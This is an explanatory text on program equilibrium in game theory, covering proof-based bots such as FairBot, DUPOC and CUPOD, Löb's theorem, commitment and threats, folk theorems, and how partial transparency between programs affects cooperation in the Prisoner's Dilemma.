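FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this because the proof that FairBot finds can be checked. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Let Q be the false statement "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot defects because Q has no proof. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove that Q has no proof. It would then also prove "if Q has a proof, then Q is true", because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, it would prove Q. But it also proves from DefectBot's code that Q is false, so it would contradict itself.

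Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues use PA+1 to mean Peano Arithmetic with this assumption as an extra axiom. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would produce a contradiction. The new axiom rules this out, so no such proof exists and FairBot defects. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot.

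None of this affects what FairBot or DefectBot earns when they play each other. It matters when another program, such as PrudentBot, tries to prove how FairBot treats DefectBot. PrudentBot has to use PA+1 for this proof.

DUPOC(k) only partly avoids the problem. It has finitely many strings to check for a given k, so when its search fails, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it fails. But that proof may be longer than k, which is why DUPOC's action against CupodTrollBot is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues use a program they call AntiBot to show that such a proof can be longer than k. AntiBot searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

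AntiBot can't find a proof of up to k characters that it defects against itself, because it would then cooperate, making the proven statement false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of that length shows that it does. This means a failed search doesn't always come with a proof of that length showing what the program does as a result.

### CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC

CUPOD(k) has the opposite default and searches for a proof of defection:

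```
CUPOD(k)(opponent_code):
    for every string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a proof that opponent_code returns D
           on input my_own_code: return D
    return C
```

When k is large enough, CUPOD and DUPOC make the same moves against both constant programs, so those matches can't be used to tell them apart.

CUPOD and DUPOC behave completely differently in self-play. CUPOD looks more generous because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, but two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other. If there is a short proof that CUPOD defects against itself, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes the proven statement true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. In self-play, both programs therefore take the action that a successful proof search triggers, whatever their default. The ε-grounded FairBot's result in self-play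 instead depends on the action it takes by default when it doesn't simulate its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues show that the symmetry between DUPOC and CUPOD is exact. Their proof system has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so swapping C and D in both players' programs swaps both of their actions. This turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CooperateBot into DefectBot. Because DUPOC and CooperateBot both cooperate when they play each other, CUPOD and DefectBot both defect.

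The symmetry also settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. Swapping C and D turns each program into the other, so their actions must be opposite. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD earns 0, while CooperateBot earns 2 against DUPOC with a large k. CooperateBot does better because its cooperation can be proved in a few lines, whereas CUPOD cooperates only because its own proof search has failed.

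Löb's theorem can even make a program constant when its author meant it to react. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against CooperateBot when k is large enough, although Critch and colleagues give the outcome as mutual cooperation. If the implication has a short proof, DIMCID finds it and defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the implication true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent being CooperateBot, so DIMCID defects against every opponent when k is large enough, though how large may depend on the opponent.

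### Responses to the two constants

The table gives each program's own action. The entries for DUPOC, CUPOD and DIMCID hold for sufficiently large k, and Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked proofs of them.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D | D | C |
| SimulatorBot | C | D | never halts |
| ε-grounded FairBot | C | D with probability 1 − ε, otherwise C | C |
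| FairBot | C | D | C |
| DUPOC(k) | C | D | C |
| CUPOD(k) | C | D | D |
| DIMCID(k) | D | D | D |

CooperateBot earns 2 against SimulatorBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Two copies of DUPOC earn no more than 2 each against each other, so CooperateBot loses nothing against DUPOC by ignoring its code. Against CliqueBot, CooperateBot earns 2 less than a copy of CliqueBot would. It loses one of those points because its text differs from CliqueBot's, and DefectBot loses that point too. CooperateBot loses the other because it can't defect in response to CliqueBot's defection.

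## Which equilibria can contain a constant program

CooperateBot does as well against DUPOC as a second DUPOC would, but CooperateBot and DUPOC are not a program equilibrium, because the player who submitted DUPOC could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead. A pair that contains a constant program is an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by switching programs. This is easy to check for the constant program's opponent, because the constant program takes the same action whatever the opponent submits.

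### When both programs are constant

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if Player 1 submits the program that always plays a and Player 2 submits the program that always plays b, the two programs form a program equilibrium exactly when (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

If (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, take any other program p′ that Player 1 could submit. Player 2's program still plays b. Against it, p′ plays some action a′, so Player 1 earns

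u₁(a′, b) ≤ u₁(a, b),

where u₁ is Player 1's payoff in the base game. The inequality holds because (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium, and it makes no difference how p′ arrived at a′. The same argument applies to Player 2, so neither player can gain.

If (a, b) is not a Nash equilibrium, one player, say Player 1, has an action a′ that earns more than a does against b. Player 1 can gain by submitting the program that always plays a′, because Player 2's constant program will still play b. So the original pair of programs was not a program equilibrium.

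The second half of the proof needs rules that allow a constant program for every action, but the first half works for any set of programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DefectBots are therefore an equilibrium however sophisticated the other available programs are, and two CooperateBots never are. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is true however much of each other's code the programs can see. The proof also covers programs that randomize but ignore their input, if a and b stand for probabilities instead of single actions.

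Two DefectBots are only a weak equilibrium, because a player could switch to CliqueBot, FairBot or DUPOC and still earn 1. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse can also cooperate or be aggressive without a lawyer. A spouse who hires a flexible lawyer does at least as well as with any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, and strictly better if the other spouse also hires one. Two tough lawyers are still an equilibrium, because neither spouse gains by being the only one to hire a flexible lawyer.

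The flexible lawyer has this advantage because there are few alternatives. If the town had a lawyer who cooperated only with tough lawyers, a tough lawyer would earn 3 against him and a flexible one only 1. In the full program game, no program is best against every opponent.

### One constant program in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Player 1 submits CooperateBot. Player 2 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so in an equilibrium Player 2's program must defect. Player 1 then earns 0, but could earn at least 1 by submitting DefectBot. So no equilibrium contains CooperateBot. The same is true of BusyCooperator and every other program that always cooperates.

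Now suppose Player 1 submits DefectBot in an equilibrium. Player 2's program, q, must defect against it, since cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1. Both players then earn 1. If q cooperated with any admissible program, Player 1 could submit that program instead and earn 2 if it cooperated with q or 3 if it defected. So q must defect against every program, but it can be a program other than DefectBot. For example, DUPOC(10) always defects, so DefectBot and DUPOC(10) form an equilibrium.

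This last argument also rules out equilibria in which two conditional programs defect against each other. Each program cooperates with some admissible program, because otherwise it would be constant, so the other player would earn more by submitting a program it cooperates with. An equilibrium also cannot have one program cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperating player would earn more by switching to DefectBot. Two conditional programs in equilibrium must therefore cooperate with each other.

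Mutual cooperation isn't sufficient for an equilibrium, as CooperateBot and DUPOC show. A player who earns 2 can improve only by getting 3, which requires a program that defects while the opponent's program still cooperates. This is impossible exactly when the opponent's program is unexploitable. If the programs use no randomness and each player submits a single program, the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has only two kinds of equilibrium. Either both programs always defect and both players earn 1, or both programs are conditional and unexploitable, cooperate with each other, and earn 2 each.

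The table applies this to some pairs from earlier, with a large k for DUPOC and CUPOD.

| Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Payoffs | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | CooperateBot | 2, 2 | Either player, with DefectBot (3) |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 0, 3 | Player 1, with DefectBot (1) |
| CooperateBot | DUPOC | 2, 2 | Player 2, with DefectBot (3) |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1, 1 | Nobody |
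| DefectBot | DUPOC | 1, 1 | Player 1, with CooperateBot (2) |
| DefectBot | CliqueBot | 1, 1 | Player 1, with CliqueBot (2) |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | 1, 1 | Either player, with CooperateBot (2) |
| DUPOC | DUPOC | 2, 2 | Nobody |

CooperateBot is the profitable switch in two of these rows, although it never appears in an equilibrium of this kind. (It can appear when players randomise over which program to submit.)

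If programs can toss coins, an input-blind program may cooperate with some probability x. In equilibrium it earns its owner 1 − x, because the other player's best reply is always to defect, so its owner would switch to DefectBot unless x is zero. Cooperation in equilibrium therefore still requires two conditional programs. But with coins, DefectBot's partner can be conditional too. Suppose q cooperates with probability 0.4 when it reads the text of CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. A player who switched from DefectBot to CooperateBot would earn 0.8 instead of 1, and no other program would earn more than 1, so DefectBot and q are an equilibrium, in which both programs defect.

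### A game in which one conditional program is enough

The need for both programs to be conditional comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, not from program games in general. In the following game, Row chooses up (U) or down (D), and Column chooses left (L) or right (R), so D no longer stands for defection.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row earns 1 more from U than from D in either column, so U strictly dominates D. Column's best reply to U is L, which makes (U, L) the only Nash equilibrium of the base game, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

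In the program game, let Row submit ConstantD, which always plays D, and let Column submit this program:

```
FollowerBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == code of ConstantD: return R
    else: return L
```

Row earns 3 with ConstantD. Playing U against R would earn Row 4, but FollowerBot plays R only against ConstantD, so any other program would face L and earn at most 2. Column earns 1, the most it can get in this game. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though ConstantD plays a strictly dominated action against every opponent.

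FollowerBot has the same weakness as CliqueBot, since adding a single space to ConstantD makes FollowerBot play L. Column could instead submit a program that runs Row's program and plays the best reply to its action, which is R against D and L against U. Row would still earn 3 by always playing D and 2 by always playing U.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses this game, with each of Row's payoffs lower by 1, to explain Stackelberg leadership. In a Stackelberg model, one player, the leader, makes a binding commitment to an action, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before choosing. The standard example in economics is a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. Conitzer points out that Row couldn't get the same result by merely announcing D. Row would then gain by playing U, and Column, expecting this, would play L. Submitting ConstantD, by contrast,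 binds Row to D.

A program game has no leader, however, because both players submit their programs at the same time. A constant U against a constant L is still an equilibrium, and Row earns only 2 in it. Row can earn 3 only if Column submits a program that reacts to D, but Column earns 1 in both equilibria.

A constant program that plays a can be in equilibrium with a program that replies b only if b is a best reply to a, since otherwise the other player would change the reply. The constant program's owner must also have no better program to submit. This is easiest to ensure if the other program punishes every alternative as harshly as possible. In the game above, R is the best reply to D, and the threat of L keeps Row from switching to U. Commitment helps Row because Column's best reply depends on what Row does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either action, so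 a constant program can't earn more than 1 in equilibrium.

Bastianello and Ismail use a similar construction to prove that every game has an equilibrium in their model, where strategies respond to actions instead of code. With two players, one uses a strategy that gives a best reply to each of the other's actions. The other uses a constant strategy, which plays the action that earns them the most given those replies.

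Row can do even better with an input-blind random program. If it plays D with probability 0.51 and U with probability 0.49, Column expects 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so R is still the best reply. Row then expects

0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49.

If Column's program plays R against exactly this text and L against everything else, the pair is an equilibrium. Lowering the probability of D towards one half brings Row's payoff towards 3.5. The program itself must toss the coin. If the coin were tossed earlier, Column's program could read the result, and Row could never expect more than 3. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that when a leader can commit to probabilities, the set of the leader's equilibrium payoffs is at least as high as the set of the same player's Nash equilibrium payoffs.

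Trouble can arise when both players want to lead. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row would like to commit to Bottom, because Column's best reply is Right, which gives Row 2 instead of the 1 Row gets in the base game's equilibrium at the top left. Column would like to commit to Left, because Row's best reply is Top, which gives Column 3. If both submit these constant programs, they play Bottom and Left and both earn nothing. This isn't an equilibrium, since Row would do better with Top against a constant Left. But two players who each expect the other to follow could easily submit these programs, and neither program could correct the mistake after reading the other's code.

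### Commitments with and without conditions

A constant program commits a player to a single action. Game theorists have also studied weaker unconditional commitments, in which a player rules out some actions but can still choose among the rest. In a model by Ludovic Renou, described in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), ruling out an action that threatens the other player can induce that player to cooperate. *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) lets two players rule out their own actions gradually over several stages, and finds that in some games this leads to outcomes that are better for both players than any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

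The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one of these games. A player who rules out defection will cooperate, and the opponent's best reply is to defect. A player who rules out cooperation has committed to defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) concludes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma, but an unconditional one is not.

A single conditional commitment can secure mutual cooperation, but only if the players commit one after the other. Suppose Column first makes a binding commitment to cooperate if Row cooperates and to defect otherwise. Row then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row cooperates, and Row's commitment needs no conditions. In a program game, the corresponding pair is CooperateBot and a program that copies its opponent's action. This pair isn't an equilibrium, because Column could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot instead. If Column commits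 first, choosing DefectBot would lead Row to defect as well, and Column would earn only 1. Harrenstein and colleagues study commitments made in a fixed order like this.

They also describe a game in which a threat achieves what no unconditional commitment could:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Column's favourite outcome is the bottom left, where it earns 3. If Column commits to Left, Row plays Top and Column earns 2. If Column commits to Right, Row plays Bottom and Column earns 1. But Column can also threaten to play Right if Row plays Top, and play Left if Row plays Bottom. Row then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so Row plays Bottom and Column earns 3.

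In the program game, Column can make this threat with a program that runs Row's program and plays Right if the output is Top and Left if it is Bottom. If programs can't randomise, Row's best response is a program that always plays Bottom, and the two programs form an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 3. The constant program here belongs to the player who gives in to the threat, whereas ConstantD in the earlier game belonged to the leader.

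Comparing texts wouldn't work for this threat. If Column's program played Left against one particular text of the constant Bottom program and Right against all other texts, Row could add a space to that text. Column's program would then play Right, and Row would earn 3.

### The lowest payoff an equilibrium can give

Column's threat cuts Row's payoff to 1, from 2 in the base game's Nash equilibrium. Such threats cannot push a player below their maximin payoff, which is the most that the player can guarantee without knowing what the opponent will do. To calculate it, we find the worst payoff that each action (or way of randomising) could lead to, and take the highest. A player can always secure this amount with a constant or input-blind random program, even if the opponent's program reads the code and chooses the most damaging reply, because the calculation already assumes that reply.

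No equilibrium can give a player less than the maximin payoff, because the player would switch to the program that guarantees it. Bastianello and Ismail prove this limit for their model by having the player deviate to a constant strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot guarantees 1 and CooperateBot guarantees 0, so the minimum is 1. This minimum applies even in equilibria where nobody submits DefectBot, such as the one with two CliqueBots, because either player could switch to it.

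Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can reach everything above the floor that the players could achieve by randomising independently. Results of this sort go by the name of folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games. There, as van der Hoek and colleagues explain, players sustain an agreement by punishing anyone who breaks it in later rounds. A program can punish in the same round, because it can find out from the code that the other player has broken the agreement. Tennenholtz's construction generalises CliqueBot:

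1. The players settle on the action, or the probabilities, that each of them is to play.
2. They all submit the same text, which lists these choices and also contains a punishment for each player.
3. Each program compares the submitted texts. If they are all identical, it plays its owner's part of the agreement.
4. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for that player.

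The punishment holds the deviating player to the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If the agreement gives everyone at least this much, nobody gains by submitting a different text. Punishing may also lower the punishers' own payoffs, but in equilibrium they never do it.

Agreements can also be unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players could agree that Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates with probability 0.75. Player 1 then expects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and Player 2 expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. Both are above 1, so the agreement can be an equilibrium. Player 1's program always cooperates in this equilibrium, but it can't be CooperateBot, because it has to defect if Player 2 submits a different program.

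The constant program guarantees a maximin payoff and the punishment imposes a minimax payoff, so the theorem would leave a gap if the two differed. They are equal for two players who can randomise. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. His result applies to any two-player game here because a punisher who cares only about lowering Player 1's payoff is in effect playing a zero-sum game against Player 1. With three or more players, the minimax payoff can be higher than the maximin payoff, because punishers who randomise independently may be unable to coordinate on the combination of actions that is worst for Player 1.

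Because the construction is as fragile as CliqueBot, Cooper and colleagues investigate whether programs that run each other could replace it. If these programs share a sequence of random numbers, they can reach every payoff combination that gives each player more than the floor, including those that need coordinated randomness. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without the shared sequence, simulation-based programs can't reach every payoff combination covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

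### Coin tosses that the opponent can't read

The payoff floor depends on whether a player can keep a coin toss hidden from the opponent's program. In matching pennies, two players each put down a penny, showing heads or tails. Row takes both pennies if they match, and Column takes both if they don't. Each player's payoff is the number of pennies they end up with, so the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0.

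If Row submits a program that always plays the same side, Column's program can read it and play the other side, so Row gets 0. A program that ignores its input and tosses a fair coin guarantees Row an average of 1, because Column's program can read the probabilities but not the result. Column also has to randomize to punish Row effectively. If the punishment were a fixed action, such as always playing heads, Row could match it and get 2, whereas a fair coin holds Row to an average of 1. So when both programs can toss hidden coins, the most Row can guarantee and the least Column can hold Row to are both 1.

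A hidden coin toss also defeats Column's threat in the game of Harrenstein and colleagues. If Row's program plays Top and Bottom with probability one half each, Row expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 against Left and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against Right. Row would prefer this program to the constant Bottom, which earns 1 under the threat. The equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 3 therefore exists only if Row cannot hide a coin toss.

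Tennenholtz's programs randomise while they run, so the floor in matching pennies is 1. Kalai and colleagues get the same floor with deterministic programs, which they call commitment devices, by leaving the randomising to the players. Each player also has a "neutral" device for every action. It plays that action whatever the opponent does, like a constant program, but the opponent's device can't distinguish one neutral device from another. In matching pennies, Row can toss a coin to choose between neutral heads and neutral tails, and Column's device has to give the same reply to both.

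Kalai and colleagues' devices can also coordinate their randomness, which Tennenholtz's single-program equilibria can't. Their example is a market that two firms can enter:

| | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| **In** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A firm that enters gets at least 1, so the floor is 1. If each firm enters independently with probability p, each firm's expected payoff is p² + 10p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/9, where it equals 25/9 (about 2.78). A fair lottery that lets only one firm enter would give each an average of 5.

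To run this lottery, each player submits a description of it, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remaining fraction to pick the outcome. This fraction is uniformly random as long as one player's number is, so the other player can't bias the lottery by choosing a particular number. If the descriptions don't match, both devices play their fallback actions. Each player draws the fallback at random from the mixture that punishes the other, so a player who deviates gets no more than the minimax payoff on average.

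Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, also lets players choose among deterministic programs at random and coordinate through a joint lottery, but there are no neutral devices. When one player deviates, the other's program runs the deviator's program to find its action, then picks the reply that hurts the deviator most. In matching pennies, a player gains nothing by tossing a coin between constant heads and constant tails, because the opponent's program reads whichever one the player submitted. The payoff a player can guarantee therefore falls to 0. An outcome where Row wins only a quarter of the time and averages half a penny can then be an equilibrium, at least approximately, whereas in Tennenholtz's model Row could do better by submitting a program that tosses a fair coin.

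This floor is the maximin payoff without randomising, because the punisher in the proof responds to the deviator's actual action. Fortnow calls it the pure minimax payoff, which is much higher in matching pennies, at 2 for each player. No outcome there could give both players 2, since there are only two pennies.

| Model | Where the randomness enters | Floor in matching pennies | Payoffs that equilibria can reach above the floor |
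|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Inside the program, while it runs | 1 | Those from independent randomising |
| Kalai and colleagues | In the choice of device, which can be neutral | 1 | Those from any joint lottery |
| Fortnow | In the choice of program, which the opponent reads | 0 | Those from any joint lottery, approximately |
| Bastianello and Ismail, without mixed strategies | Nowhere | 0 | Those from single pairs of actions |

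Fortnow's theorem also requires that each player could earn more than the floor. In his model, each step a player's program takes slightly reduces that player's payoff. He gives a game in which Row can never earn more than 1 and can guarantee 1 by playing U. If Row's program reads its opponent's code before acting, Row gets a little less than 1, so Row does better with a constant program that plays U at once. Column's best reply is then to play L, which rules out any equilibrium in which Row sometimes plays U and Column always plays R.

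## When programs cannot see each other, all of them act as constants

CliqueBot cooperates only when the code it receives matches its own. If every program received an empty input instead of its opponent's code, CliqueBot would never find a match, so it would defect against everyone, including its own copies. Its action would still depend on its input, but that input would be the same for every opponent.

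### A belief in place of the code

Duclaux and colleagues model the whole range between a blank page and the full code. In their model, a program receives a belief, which gives each admissible program a probability of being the opponent. A transparency map τ determines which belief each opponent produces. If Player 1 submits p and Player 2 submits q, then p receives τ(q) and q receives τ(p), so their actions are

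p(τ(q)) and q(τ(p)).

Under full transparency, τ(q) assigns probability 1 to q, and the result is the ordinary program game. At the other extreme, τ is constant, so every opponent produces the same belief μ. Program p then plays p(μ) against everyone, just as the constant program for that action would. Choosing a program is therefore equivalent to choosing an action, so the equilibrium outcomes are those of the base game.

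Duclaux and colleagues study eight programs that use the same rule to act on their beliefs. Each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. The table shows what happens when the belief gives all eight programs the same probability, whoever the opponent is.

| Program | Rule for an opponent it can identify | Number of the eight it cooperates with | Action at α = 0.5 | Action at α = 0.8 |
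|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | 8 | C | C |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 6 | C | D |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 5 | C | D |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or SimulatorBot | 5 | C | D |
| CUPOD | Defect if there is a proof that the opponent defects | 5 | C | D |
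| DUPOC | Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | 3 | D | D |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1 | D | D |
| DefectBot | Defect | 0 | D | D |

DUPOC, for example, would cooperate with three of the eight, which have a total probability of 0.375, so it defects at both levels of caution.

At α = 0.5, CooperateBot and DBot both always cooperate. CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates under any transparency map. DBot always cooperates only because its input never changes in this setting, and it will react again if the map starts to distinguish between opponents. When neither program's action can change, the equilibrium test is the same as for two constant programs, so the two actions must be a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

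The reason does matter if the opponent can still read the code. ConstantD earned Row a payoff of 3 against FollowerBot because FollowerBot read its text and played R. If Column's program could not read Row's code, Row would have no reason to submit ConstantD.

### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

A map can reveal something about the opponent and still have the same effect as one that reveals nothing. Suppose some programs contain the comment "this program is friendly", and each program can detect only whether its opponent's code contains it. Player 2 submits a program that cooperates if the comment is there and defects otherwise. If Player 1 submits a CooperateBot with the comment, both earn 2. But if Player 1 instead submits a DefectBot with the same comment, Player 2's program receives the same belief and still cooperates, so Player 1 earns 3.

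Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program p that the player could submit, every belief μ that it could receive and every action x, there is an admissible program r such that

τ(r) = τ(p) and r(μ) = x.

The first condition means that the opponent's program can't distinguish r from p. The second means that r takes the action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria, in which each player submits a single program, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

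1. Suppose p and q are an equilibrium in which p plays a and q plays b. Let x be a best reply to b.
2. Player 1 has a program r that plays x on the belief p receives, and that q can't distinguish from p.
3. If Player 1 submits r instead, q still plays b, so Player 1 earns u₁(x, b).
4. Since p and q are an equilibrium, this is no more than u₁(a, b). So a is also a best reply to b.
5. The same argument shows that b is a best reply to a, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium.

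Conversely, the constant programs for any pure Nash equilibrium remain an equilibrium under every map.

Steps 1 to 4 hold even if only Player 1 can deviate without being detected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 must then defect, and Player 2 must also defect to avoid earning 0. Hiding one player's behaviour is therefore enough to rule out mutual cooperation, even if that player's program can read everything about the other.

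A player has undetectable deviations only if every group of indistinguishable programs contains at least one program for each of the player's actions. Under full transparency, each program is in a group of its own, so no player with two or more actions has undetectable deviations. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs makes such deviations easier, because a player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others.

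### Partial and noisy observation

Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, used a similar idea to study security patrols. An attacker can watch a defender for a long time before acting, but some of the defender's measures look the same from outside. He gives this example, in which Row is the defender:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
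| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Column observes nothing, Row plays a, Column replies with B, and Row gets 2. If Column can observe how often Row plays each action, Row can play a and b half the time each. Column is then willing to play A, which gives Row 6.5. Now suppose Column cannot tell a from b, or c from d. Row can no longer persuade Column that it will play b, because a looks the same and always gives Row a higher payoff. Row does best by playing a and d half the time each, while Column plays A and B equally often. Row then gets 3.5, which is more than it gets with no observation but less than with full observation.

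Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. The game with ConstantD shows how this can happen. Suppose Row chooses between constant programs for U and D, and Column's program receives a report of Row's action that is wrong 5% of the time. If Column is certain that Row will play D, it should play R even when the report is U, because that report must be a mistake. But Row could then earn 4 by playing U instead of 3 by playing D, so there is no pure equilibrium in which Row plays D.

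van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example here, Row chooses the program for D with probability 0.95. Column plays R after a report of D, and plays L about 56% of the time after a report of U. Row expects about 2.94, which is only slightly less than 3.

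### How strongly the signal must respond

A signal can reveal very little and still support cooperation, as long as it changes when a player's behaviour does. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. If this number is always the same, the equilibria are those of the base game. But two possible values are enough to support any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The number can be 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise.

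The number can also be noisy. In one example from the paper, each player chooses a cutoff, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that cutoff. The number is the gap between the two cutoffs plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose 1, their programs always cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player lowers their cutoff to 0.9, their program cooperates with probability 0.8 and the opponent's with probability 0.9. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and mutual defection earns 1, so the player who deviates expects 2.9. They earn less than 3 because the gap between the cutoffs makes the opponent cooperate less often.

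In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) calculate how strong such a response must be when players choose numbers instead of programs. Player 1 chooses θ₁, Player 2 chooses θ₂, and Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ is an increasing function that converts any number into a probability. Player 2 cooperates with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). If γ = 0, every choice is an input-blind random program. With the payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 1 used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2. Starting from θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, a small increase in θ₁ raises Player 2's probability of cooperating γ times as much as it raises Player 1's. Player 1 therefore gains from the increase if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2.

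This result describes only the first steps of learning from near that starting point. But when Todorov and colleagues simulated players who repeatedly adjusted their own number to earn more, the switch from defection to cooperation occurred near the predicted value in four games.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) derives a similar condition for people. The philosopher David Gauthier called players transparent if others can see their intentions completely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people are at least "translucent". Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate, but believes that with probability m the other will detect any plan to defect and respond by defecting. Cooperating earns 2, and defecting earns 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m on average. Cooperating is better if m exceeds one half, the same threshold as for γ.

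### The transparency thresholds

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much their eight programs could learn about each other. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

The beliefs came from two kinds of signal. The behavioural signal gives more probability to programs that act like the actual opponent, measured by how many of the eight programs the two treat differently. The syntactic signal gives more probability to programs with code similar to the opponent's, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. The transparency level is the proportion of the uncertainty about the opponent that a signal removes. At a level of 0.48, about as much uncertainty remains as there would be among three equally likely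 programs.

The researchers tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution, and computed the equilibria each time, including those where players randomise over programs. The table shows the lowest level at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
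| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With the behavioural signal and caution 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium at level 0.47, but at 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation also exists. At all higher levels, cooperative equilibria exist alongside mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All populations at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. Most populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection, but those in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal cycled without settling.

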